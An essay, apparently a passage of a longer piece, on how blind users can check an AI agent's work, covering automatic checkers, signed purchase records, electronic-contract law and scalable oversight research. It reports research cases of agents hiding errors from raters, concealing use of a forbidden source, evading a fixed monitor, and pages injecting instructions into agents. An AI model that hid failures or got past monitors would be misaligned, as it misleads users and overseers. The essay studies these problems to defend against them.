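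The software should group similar changes, because 41 separate announcements would take minutes to hear. Users also have to remember what they asked for. If the agent sets the font to Arial but doesn't set the requested size, the list of changes will include the font but won't show that the size was missed. The list can also give a chart's new position without showing that the chart now covers a table.

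An automatic pass-or-fail result is less useful than the list. Benchmarks often use scripts that test the final state of a file, and *Agentic Reward Modeling* describes a manual audit of such scripts. The audit found no failed runs among those the scripts had passed, but its two annotators found 37 and 35 successful runs among those the scripts had rejected, agreeing on 34. In one case, the agent had added a column at position D, while the script checked only column C. A user who hears "new column at D" can decide whether that is acceptable.

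### Asking a sighted person

A sighted person who checks how a chart looks also sees whatever else is on the screen. A friend who checks the frying pan on the order page may see the user's other purchases, and a volunteer who confirms one payment on a bank page may learn the balance. The risks depend on who is helping. A neighbour probably wouldn't copy an account number, as a stranger might, but the user may mind more if the neighbour learns about a debt or a hospital appointment.

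The user can limit this by sending one picture instead of sharing the whole screen, and by checking the text themselves. Even then, they can't see what else the picture contains. An agent that prepares the picture should crop it to the chart, and ordinary software should list any remaining text.

Sighted people also miss errors. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had outside annotators judge 106 recorded runs of a web agent, first unaided and then after reading an automatic checker's verdict and reasons. The annotators changed 16.6% of their judgements about whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. The researchers attribute these changes to failures the annotators had missed, though some annotators may simply have deferred to the checker. A friend who glances at the result has less evidence than the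 annotators, who had the record of the whole run.

### How a second model checks the first

*Morae* lets the user request a visual check after a task. GPT-4o operates the browser, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from a different company, inspects the result. The paper's technical evaluation tested at which points the agent paused, so it doesn't show how many mistakes this check catches.

A different model may make different mistakes from the agent, but the benefit of using one depends on how often it makes the same ones. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and gets 10 wrong. A checker misses 20% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of the 90 correct tasks. In the second column, the checker also makes the same mistake as the agent on five of the 10 wrong tasks, and misses 20% of the other five.

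| | Independent mistakes | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Errors passed because the checker shares them | 0 | 5 |
| Other errors missed | 2 | 1 |
| Errors left undetected | 2 | 6 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 4 |
| False alarms | 9 | 9 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 47% | 31% |
| Chance that a passed task is wrong | 2.4% | 6.9% |

One task in ten is wrong before any check. A pass from the independent checker reduces that risk by about three quarters, while a pass from the other checker reduces it by less than a third. The user can't easily tell which kind of checker they have, because both raise a similar number of alarms (17 from the independent checker and 13 from the other).

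An agent and its checker often make the same error because they share an ambiguous request or incomplete evidence. Both may take "next Friday" to mean 16 October when the user meant a different Friday, and the checker will then approve a ticket for the wrong day. If the checker works only from the agent's screenshots, it can't find a problem on a page that the agent never opened. Using a different model as the checker doesn't solve either problem. It would help more if the checker opened the order page itself and told the user which date it assumed.

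### How accurate are current checkers?

Rosset and colleagues built a checker called the Universal Verifier, which reviews a recorded run as follows:

1. It writes a list of criteria from the user's request alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them.
2. It scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, then examines the most relevant ones.
3. It scores the run with and without the screenshots. A difference can expose a claim that the screen doesn't support.
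4. It searches separately for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the cart.
5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and locates any failures.

The first step helps catch dropped requirements, because "size 14" stays on the list even if the agent forgot it. The fifth step requires assumptions about what users will accept. For example, the researchers assume that someone who wants a restaurant table is usually flexible about the booking website. A blind user may not be flexible if only one of the sites works well with their screen reader.

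The researchers compared the Universal Verifier with two older checkers, WebJudge and the one from WebVoyager. Their own experts labelled 140 runs, and the outside annotators labelled the other 106. Each table cell shows the result for the 140 runs first.

| Checker and model | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
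| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

The Universal Verifier missed far fewer failures than the others, but it rejected almost a third (31%) of successful runs. Its 8% rate of missed failures is probably a fairer estimate than the 1%, because the researchers refined the verifier on the 140 runs that produced the lower figure. The 31% is less certain, since the published rates imply that only about 17 of the 106 runs were successful. Giving the older checkers a newer model made them miss fewer failures but reject more successes, so part of the improvement came from being stricter.

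Other tests had both better and worse results. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), people re-scored 480 runs that an automatic judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected. They found that 475 of the accepted runs were complete successes and five were partial ones, and that 25 of the rejected runs were successes. These counts and the reported overall agreement of 97% imply that the judge passed about 1% of flawed runs and rejected 4% or 5% of good ones. The runs took place in an environment built for agents, where success may be easier to judge than on live websites. A verifier in *ANCHOR* (2026) agreed with people on 87 of 100 runs, and most of the disagreements were borderline. On AgentRewardBench, an older set of 1,302 runs that Rosset and colleagues discuss, at least 30% of the runs that each AI judge passed were failures.

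A checker's error rate also depends on which agent it checks. Rosset and colleagues ran the Universal Verifier on nearly 3,000 runs from three benchmarks and compared its verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own checkers. When the agent was Fara-7B, a small model, the benchmarks' checkers passed 60%, 23% and 25% of the runs that the Universal Verifier marked as failures. When the agent used GPT-5, they passed 72%, 49% and 49%. A stronger agent's failures may be harder to spot, or the checkers may share more of GPT-5's mistakes. The Universal Verifier also makes errors, so these percentages are approximate, but the pattern suggests that developers should retest a checker when they upgrade the agent.

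### What a false alarm costs

When a checker rejects a correct run, it does little harm in a benchmark, but a blind user has to investigate. The three-minute check in the earlier example, which finds eight errors in ten, saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 12.5%. If one job in ten is wrong, the user skips the check and loses an average of 180 seconds per job to errors.

Suppose the user now has a checker that passes 8% of failed jobs and rejects 31% of successful ones. In 100 jobs, it flags about 37, of which nine have failed. About 25% of flagged jobs are therefore wrong, so they are worth checking. Only about 1.3% of the other 63 are wrong, so the user can leave those unchecked. The average loss falls to about 114 seconds per job, even though three in four flagged jobs had succeeded. This excludes the time needed to run the checker and hear its result.

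This works only if the user keeps responding to alarms. *E-valuator* (2025) presents a method for limiting the false alarm rate, the chance that a checker flags a successful run, so that people have reason to trust the alarms. But a fixed limit is less reassuring as agents improve, because a larger share of the alarms are false. If an agent gets only two tasks in 100 wrong, and a checker catches 80% of errors with a 10% false alarm rate, about six in seven of its alarms will be false. An alarm is easier to follow up if it names the doubtful detail, as in "I couldn't confirm the pan's size", because the user can check that one thing in a few seconds.

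### When the page itself misleads

A page can mislead an agent by accident or by design. A shop might display "Thank you" before the user has paid, or add delivery insurance through a pre-ticked box. A checker that reads the same page can easily reach the same wrong conclusion.

Some pages contain instructions meant to manipulate AI models, such as to choose a particular product or to report success. This is called prompt injection. A second model that reads the page receives the same instructions and may follow them too. Because someone can deliberately cause both models to make the same error, their ordinary error rates are a poor guide to the risk.

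A record that reaches the user by another route helps because the page's author doesn't control it. The bank's alert gives the amount the bank approved, whatever total the page displayed. It is safer to open the order page by typing the shop's address or using a bookmark, since a link from the suspicious page may lead to another page by the same author. None of these checks guarantees that the seller is honest, because a fraudulent shop can charge the expected amount, send a receipt, and never deliver the pan.

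### Signed purchase records

Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for purchases by agents, on the assumption that developers can't prevent prompt injection. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every AI model involved in a purchase as a possible attacker. The protocol therefore relies on signed records called mandates, which ordinary software has to check. (Earlier descriptions of AP2 call them Intent and Cart Mandates.)

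A digital signature shows who approved a record and whether anyone has changed it since. When the user is present, the frying pan purchase would work like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and Copper Lane signs a checkout record with the items and the price.
2. The agent passes the details to a "trusted surface", such as a digital wallet, a browser or a separate part of the agent's app. No AI model may run this surface.
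3. The surface displays the details. The user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the surface signs two mandates.
4. The Checkout Mandate authorises that exact cart. The Payment Mandate names the payee, the amount and the card. Both contain a code calculated from the shop's record, so neither will match if someone changes the cart.
5. The shop and the payment companies verify the mandates and return signed receipts.

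If the user won't be present for the purchase, they can sign limits instead, such as a list of acceptable products and a maximum price. The agent must first repeat what it thinks it should buy, so the user can correct it if it has misunderstood a phrase like "next Friday". The agent can then sign for any purchase within those limits.

The mandates and receipts can prove what the user's signature covered and whether the shop accepted the order, but not that the agent made a good choice. In one example in the documentation, the user accepts a shoe in red or blue, and the agent may buy either. If content on a malicious page leads the agent to make a poor choice, the limits only restrict how bad the result can be. A user who signs for "sparkling water, plain or lemon" at least knows there is a choice, but the protocol can't add an option the agent never mentioned.

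Whoever builds the trusted surface determines whether a blind user can read the details before signing. AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, doesn't mention accessibility. The content should be easy to read aloud, since a sample confirmation is text listing the seller, item, quantity, price and total. That sample omits the return policy, although a sample of the shop's signed record includes one. If a developer displays the confirmation as an unlabelled image, the user may have to ask an AI to read it, and would then depend on a model again at the step the protocol was designed to protect.

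An unreadable confirmation could also count against the user later because, according to AP2, the mandates can serve as evidence of what the user saw. A fingerprint on an inaccessible screen proves that the user approved something, but not that they knew what it was. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's advice to merchants and payment providers, recommends recording what the consumer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. For a blind user, that record should include the text the surface made available to the screen reader.

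There is still time to add such a requirement. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (Google, *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The alliance is drawing on AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a Mastercard proposal, for its own specifications (FIDO Alliance, 2026). For now, customers can benefit only if the shop supports the protocol. An agent that clicks through an ordinary checkout page leaves only the usual receipt.

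### Undoing and cancelling

If the user finds a mistake in time, the easiest remedy is to undo it. *Morae* proposes that agents ask a question such as "Page numbers added—accept or undo?" and provide links for inspecting the changes. The undo option is most useful if it restores a saved copy. If an agent has made 20 changes to a document, the program's own undo command might reverse only the last one. If the agent instead tries to reverse each change itself, the user has to check that work too.

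Outside a document, undoing an action usually means taking another one. The user can change the repair request under My Repairs and send the wrong Sam a correction. They can cancel the frying pan before the shop dispatches it or return it afterwards. The user needs separate evidence that each of these steps worked. If the agent says "I cancelled the order", that is another completion report, so the user should look for the cancellation e-mail and later for the refund.

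### Does the law let the user reverse an agent's mistake?

If the shop refuses to cancel, the user may want to argue that the contract isn't binding. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) covers many electronic contracts. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

Under Section 10 of the Act, an individual can avoid the effect of an order that resulted from their own error in dealing with another person's "electronic agent", such as a shop's automated checkout, if that system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. To do so, they must promptly notify the shop when they learn of the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

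The rule fits a person who uses the checkout themselves much better than one who sends an AI agent:

| What happened | Does the error rule apply? |
|---|---|
| The user types 10 pans instead of one, and the checkout offers no chance to correct it | Yes, if the user meets the other conditions |
| The user makes the same mistake, but the checkout shows a review page | No. The general law of mistake applies |
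| The user asks for one pan, and their own agent orders 10 | Probably not, because the individual made no error |
| The user mistakenly tells their own agent to order 10 | Unclear. The error was theirs, but they made it in dealing with their own agent |

The official comment on section 10 supports this narrow reading, because it limits the rule to human error and leaves errors by an electronic agent to other rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes a broader right, which lets individuals avoid transactions by AI agents if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. That reading would help blind users considerably, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording about another person's electronic agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) calls the practical implications "complex and largely untested", and a court could still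 take the broader view.

A review page may count as an opportunity to correct the order even if the agent clicked through it before the user heard it. According to Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur*, it is also unclear whether a shop that shows its return policy to an AI agent has told the consumer about it. The user can't simply argue that they were unaware of the contract. The Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction*, the state's version of another UETA section, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed them.

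Another rule in Section 10, which Massachusetts enacted as *Change or error during transmission of electronic record*, might help. If two parties have agreed to use a security procedure that detects errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of a transmission error that the other would have detected by following it too. Signed mandates might count as such a procedure if the user and the shop had agreed to use them. The user could then have grounds to avoid an order for 10 pans if the shop accepted it without checking the user's signed limit of one, though this use of the rule is speculative.

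Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* predicts that the first major conflicts will be over mistaken purchases, unexpected renewals and wrong products. It adds that a company may know its agent acted sensibly and still be unable to prove that the user authorised the result. A user who finds a mistake should therefore notify the shop at once and keep the exact wording of their request with the receipt. If the request was for one pan and the receipt lists 10, the shop may agree to a return without a legal argument.

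## What does this share with overseeing AI work that no person can inspect?

A receipt for 10 pans is useful evidence because it comes from the shop and the user can read it. AI safety researchers study cases with no such record, where a person has to judge an AI system's work from a limited view that the system can influence. These cases are part of scalable oversight, the wider problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors. A blind user who has only a completion report also has a limited view, though for a different reason, so some of the same remedies may help.

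### A robot hand and a diamond

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) is a well-known early example. Researchers trained simulated robots by showing a person two short video clips at a time and asking which came closer to the goal. A program learned to predict the person's choices, and the robot learned to do whatever the program scored highly. One robot learned a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour. The robot accumulated about 70 hours of practice, so the person can have seen only a small part of what it did.

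The researchers wanted another robot to grasp an object. Instead, it moved its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. Once the robot came across a position that won approval, training reinforced it, so the behavior required no plan to deceive anyone. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

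*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a harder, imaginary case in which an AI system controls a vault that protects a diamond. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show after each of many sequences of actions, then chooses a sequence whose predicted picture people would like. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would still look fine.

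Christiano and colleagues think independent cameras and sensors are a sensible precaution but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools every device. They would rather train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The system predicted the camera's picture, so it should have information about what produced it.

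People can train the system only on questions they can answer themselves. On those questions, a system that reports what is true gives the same answers as one that reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the person would be wrong. If people get some of the training answers wrong, training favours the system that copies their beliefs. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, still aims to distinguish a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to.

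Suppose a developer uses corrections from users to train an agent to write completion reports. Where users can easily check the result, a truthful agent and one that tells them what they expect to hear will get the same corrections. Their reports would differ on things users hadn't checked, such as a form's default contact method or a chart legend that covers a bar.

### How training can reward a hidden failure

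Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training AI models on people's preferences. Earlier theory assumed that the people who rate the model see everything that happened. In this analysis, the rater sees only an observation, such as a log, and forms a belief about the events behind it. When the rater compares two runs, the chance that they prefer the first is

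*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(*V*₁ − *V*₂))).

*V*₁ and *V*₂ are the values the rater expects the two runs to have, given the logs, and *β* measures how consistently the rater picks the run that seems better. The true values don't appear in the formula. Training that ignores the difference between expected and true values therefore makes the model's work look as good as possible to the rater, which may not make it good.

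In one example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. It can install CUDA normally, in which case the log records any error, or it can suppress error messages. If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, either the installation failed and the agent hid the error, or the agent stopped after the drivers. Suppose the rater considers these two explanations equally likely. With the paper's reward values and a penalty of one point for hiding an error, the possible outcomes are:

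| What happened | True value | Value the rater infers from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Both installations worked | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed and the agent hid the error | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stopped after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

The rater infers −2 in the last two cases because that is halfway between −5 and 1. The hidden failure is the worst outcome, but it looks better to the rater than the reported failure. If *β* is 1, the rater prefers the hidden failure in 88% of comparisons.

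If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the averages are:

| What the agent does with errors | True average | Average as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs them | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hides them | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training will therefore teach the agent to hide its errors, even though hiding them makes its work less useful. A more suspicious rater could prevent this, but they would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above 83% whenever the log didn't mention CUDA. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated rater's choices, the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the theory predicted.

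They call this deceptive inflation. An agent shows it if, compared with an agent that acts in the truly best way, it makes the rater overestimate its results more on average and also looks better to the rater. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

The opposite fault is overjustification, where the agent leads the rater to underestimate its work less but makes the work itself less valuable. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting recounting last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. In their technical example, an agent installs Python and then NumPy, an add-on. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as stopping after Python. The agent can print a long record as proof, but this makes the result one point worse for the reader.

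Suppose the NumPy installation also works half the time. If the rater thinks there is less than a 30% chance that silence means success, training leads the agent to print the long record. If the rater puts the chance higher, the agent learns to skip NumPy, because then no error can appear. The best behaviour is to install NumPy quietly, but training doesn't produce it whatever chance the rater assigns.

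These examples illustrate a theorem. If the events fully determine what the rater sees, and training picks a policy that looks better than the truly best one, the chosen policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

### A blind user as the rater

The terms correspond quite closely to a blind user who rates an agent after each errand:

| In the theory | For the blind user |
|---|---|
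| State: what actually happened | Every page, field and result in the errand |
| Observation: what reaches the rater | The completion report, any sounds, and whatever the user reads with a screen reader |
| Belief | What the user concludes from these |
| True value | How useful the errand was |
| Deceptive inflation | The agent leaves a failed step out of its report and gets a better rating |
| Overjustification | The agent reads out proof of every step, and the errand costs more time than it should |

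Speech could make the choice between these two faults harder, because a long record probably takes more effort to listen to than to skim. In the NumPy example, if the penalty for the record is three points instead of one, the agent skips the installation once the rater's trust in silence exceeds 10%. The short summaries that suit a listener therefore work best when a summary that mentions no problem reliably means there was none.

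This is only an analogy, because Lang and colleagues used simulated raters and didn't study blind users. They also deliberately left out agents that report the outcomes of their own actions to people, such as one that manages someone's savings and falsely says they are growing. The theorem therefore doesn't cover completion reports. Including them would probably make the problem worse, since an agent can write anything in a report.

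Some evidence suggests that real language models respond to the same incentive. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to answer questions by searching. The models could also use a forbidden source that contained the answers. Before training, they used it for less than 1% of questions. After training that rewarded only task success, they used it for more than 99%, and for between 5% and 15% of questions they presented the result as if it came from an ordinary search. The experiment measured cheating and its concealment rather than false completion reports, and it did not involve human raters.

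One blind user's ratings would have little influence on a commercial agent, because developers train on feedback from many people. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's users could rate answers without seeing the web pages behind them, and that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on those ratings. An agent may therefore learn to leave things out of its reports mainly from sighted people who rated those reports without checking what it had done. Blind users would get the same agent, but the omissions would be harder for them to discover.

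A user who discovers that a report is wrong may not be able to tell why. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that an evaluator who sees only an agent's outputs can't always distinguish concealment from a lack of ability. The difference matters because having the agent read the page again may correct a misreading, but won't help if training has taught the agent to leave out failures.

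The benchmark *AgentDecept* (2026) counts a fact as disclosed only if the model itself tells the user, even when the fact appears in the output of its tools. Under that standard, which would suit blind users, an agent that leaves the contact method as "Letter" has disclosed this only if it says so, even if the word is visible in a remote browser.

### Critics, debates and explanations

Researchers have proposed several ways to help an overseer with a limited view, such as training a second model as a critic that looks for faults in the agent's work. In Li and colleagues' system, the critic reads the full record of a run and must identify the suspicious behaviour, quote evidence from the record, and explain how the evidence supports the accusation. Ordinary software first checks that the quotations appear in the record, and then another model judges whether the explanation follows from them.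 The agent loses reward if the accusation holds up, and the critic loses reward if it doesn't.

The test used a simulated online shop where agents could cheat with two forbidden tools. With the trained critic, the three models completed between 67% and 86% of the shopping tasks without cheating. With a critic that didn't continue to learn, they completed between 0% and 81%. In a separate role-playing test, a fixed monitor reduced deception at first, but deception rose sharply once the agent found wording that got past the monitor.

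When Li and colleagues removed the simplest component, the software that checked the quotations, the judging model accepted about half of the critic's unfounded accusations, and the agent kept using the forbidden source for nearly every question. A critic can also look for evidence in the agent's written reasoning, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. However, the findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to try.

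In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Each debater is meant to expose the other's false claims. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on little-known scientific and technological topics, in experiments with 507 people in total. Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy in choosing between two answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting figure is low because the researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic.

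A single AI adviser that argued for one answer didn't help. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, where debate raised accuracy by 6.9% and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

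An agent that reports on its own work is also a single adviser, so these results are a warning against relying on a more fluent report. They probably overstate the danger, because the experimenters made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, while a good agent's reports are usually true.

Debate is a poor way for a blind user to check an ordinary errand because it takes too long to hear. Each debater in the experiment by Carro and colleagues had three turns of up to 100 words, so a full debate could take 200 seconds at an ordinary speaking rate, longer than the three-minute screen-reader check in the earlier example.

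Debate might be worth the time for visual results, which a screen reader can't check. Two models could argue about whether a chart's legend covers a bar. Carro and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. A picture is similarly hidden from a blind user. But the debate would still depend on at least one model reading the chart correctly.

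Developers could also use debate in training, so that users wouldn't have to listen to it. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which this reduced reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns reward without doing the intended task. Another study they cite found that debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Carro and colleagues' own results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop wasn't statistically significant.

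*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which studies this use of debate, cites 2025 research that compared four oversight methods. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

The most useful remedy for a blind user is probably an explanation that comes with evidence the user can check. In the experiment described earlier, source passages made AI-generated answers quicker to check, and a critic could provide similar evidence about an errand. For example, it could report "Your contacts include two people called Sam Reid", which takes about three seconds to hear, and link to both entries. The evidence has to be text or a working control, not a screenshot.

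Lang and colleagues also suggest changing the training. If the developer knows what raters believe when they see a particular log, the training can account for it. This produced the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases. It didn't in the fourth, where the agent hid errors, because even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs left some of the rater's preferences unknown. Developers would also have to find out what screen-reader users infer when an agent doesn't mention something, which can differ from person to person. A more practical option, which the paper also mentions, is to combine cheap ratings based on a partial view with some expensive ratings based on the full record. Blind users would benefit from this without doing any extra checking.

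### Access and competence

A blind user's situation is much closer to the robot hand example than to the vault example. OpenAI's evaluators knew what a grasp was and could judge one once the picture showed depth. Likewise, a blind user who hears that the landlord will reply by letter understands the problem without an explanation. In the vault example, people have the whole video and the full list of actions but still can't tell whether the diamond is safe.

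Someone who lacks only access to the information can often get it from another source, such as a sighted person or a bank alert, but the vault has no such source if its system can fool every sensor. The argument against relying on sensors is also weak when the agent is buying a frying pan. An agent would have to plan a fraud to fool the user's bank and the shop as well, and an agent that has misread a date isn't doing that.

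The comparison also fails when only the user knows the right answer. In the debates about science, the researchers knew the correct answers. Whether someone should buy plain or lemon water depends only on their preference. Which Sam Reid should let the engineer in is a matter of fact, but the user knows it and the agent doesn't. Research on scalable oversight usually assumes that the AI system knows more than its overseer. In these cases the user knows more, so a short question from the agent is better than any debate.

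### When sighted users can't watch either

The parallel is closer when agents work in the background. Lang and colleagues expected this in 2024, when they noted that some of an AI assistant's work already happened out of its users' sight and that people were taking longer to evaluate all of it. A sighted user running 10 agents, each performing eight actions a minute, would have to follow 80 actions a minute, or more than one a second. That user would have to rely on reports, as a blind user does.

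But this removes only the sighted user's advantage in watching the agent work. Sighted users can still check a finished result faster. Using the earlier figures of five seconds for a glance and three minutes for a screen-reader check, checking 10 results takes a sighted user 50 seconds and a blind user half an hour. The difference would be smaller for agents that work through text commands or direct connections to a service, because these may leave no screen to look at, and both users would then have to read the same log.

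If sighted users also need good reports, developers have a stronger commercial reason to write them, but blind users won't necessarily benefit. A developer might show the 10 agents as coloured tiles that turn red when something goes wrong, so that a sighted user can spot the problem quickly. A blind user would need the same information as a text list with the problems first.

### Does the comparison misdescribe blind users?

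Blindness is arguably a bad model for ignorance. Experienced screen-reader users check their own work carefully and may find errors that sighted people miss. Using them as an example of overseers who can't understand the work would be inaccurate and insulting.

The theory concerns a rater with a limited view and doesn't assume limited ability. In Lang and colleagues' results, the rater can be perfectly rational and update their beliefs correctly after each observation. They can still reward a hidden failure, because the log doesn't contain the information they need. The gap between apparent and true value disappears if the rater also knows exactly how the agent behaves, but Lang and colleagues rightly call this unrealistic.

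The objection is still right that the model's rater relies on whatever the log provides, whereas skilled users look for more evidence. The person who called the extension number that Be My AI had misread got better evidence than any description could provide. How much a blind user can observe also depends on whether the developer makes the agent's pages readable.

Researchers shouldn't test oversight tools for blind users on sighted people wearing blindfolds. These participants couldn't see the screen but would have none of blind users' skill in working without sight, so the tests would probably favour tools that explain too much and give too little access to the evidence.
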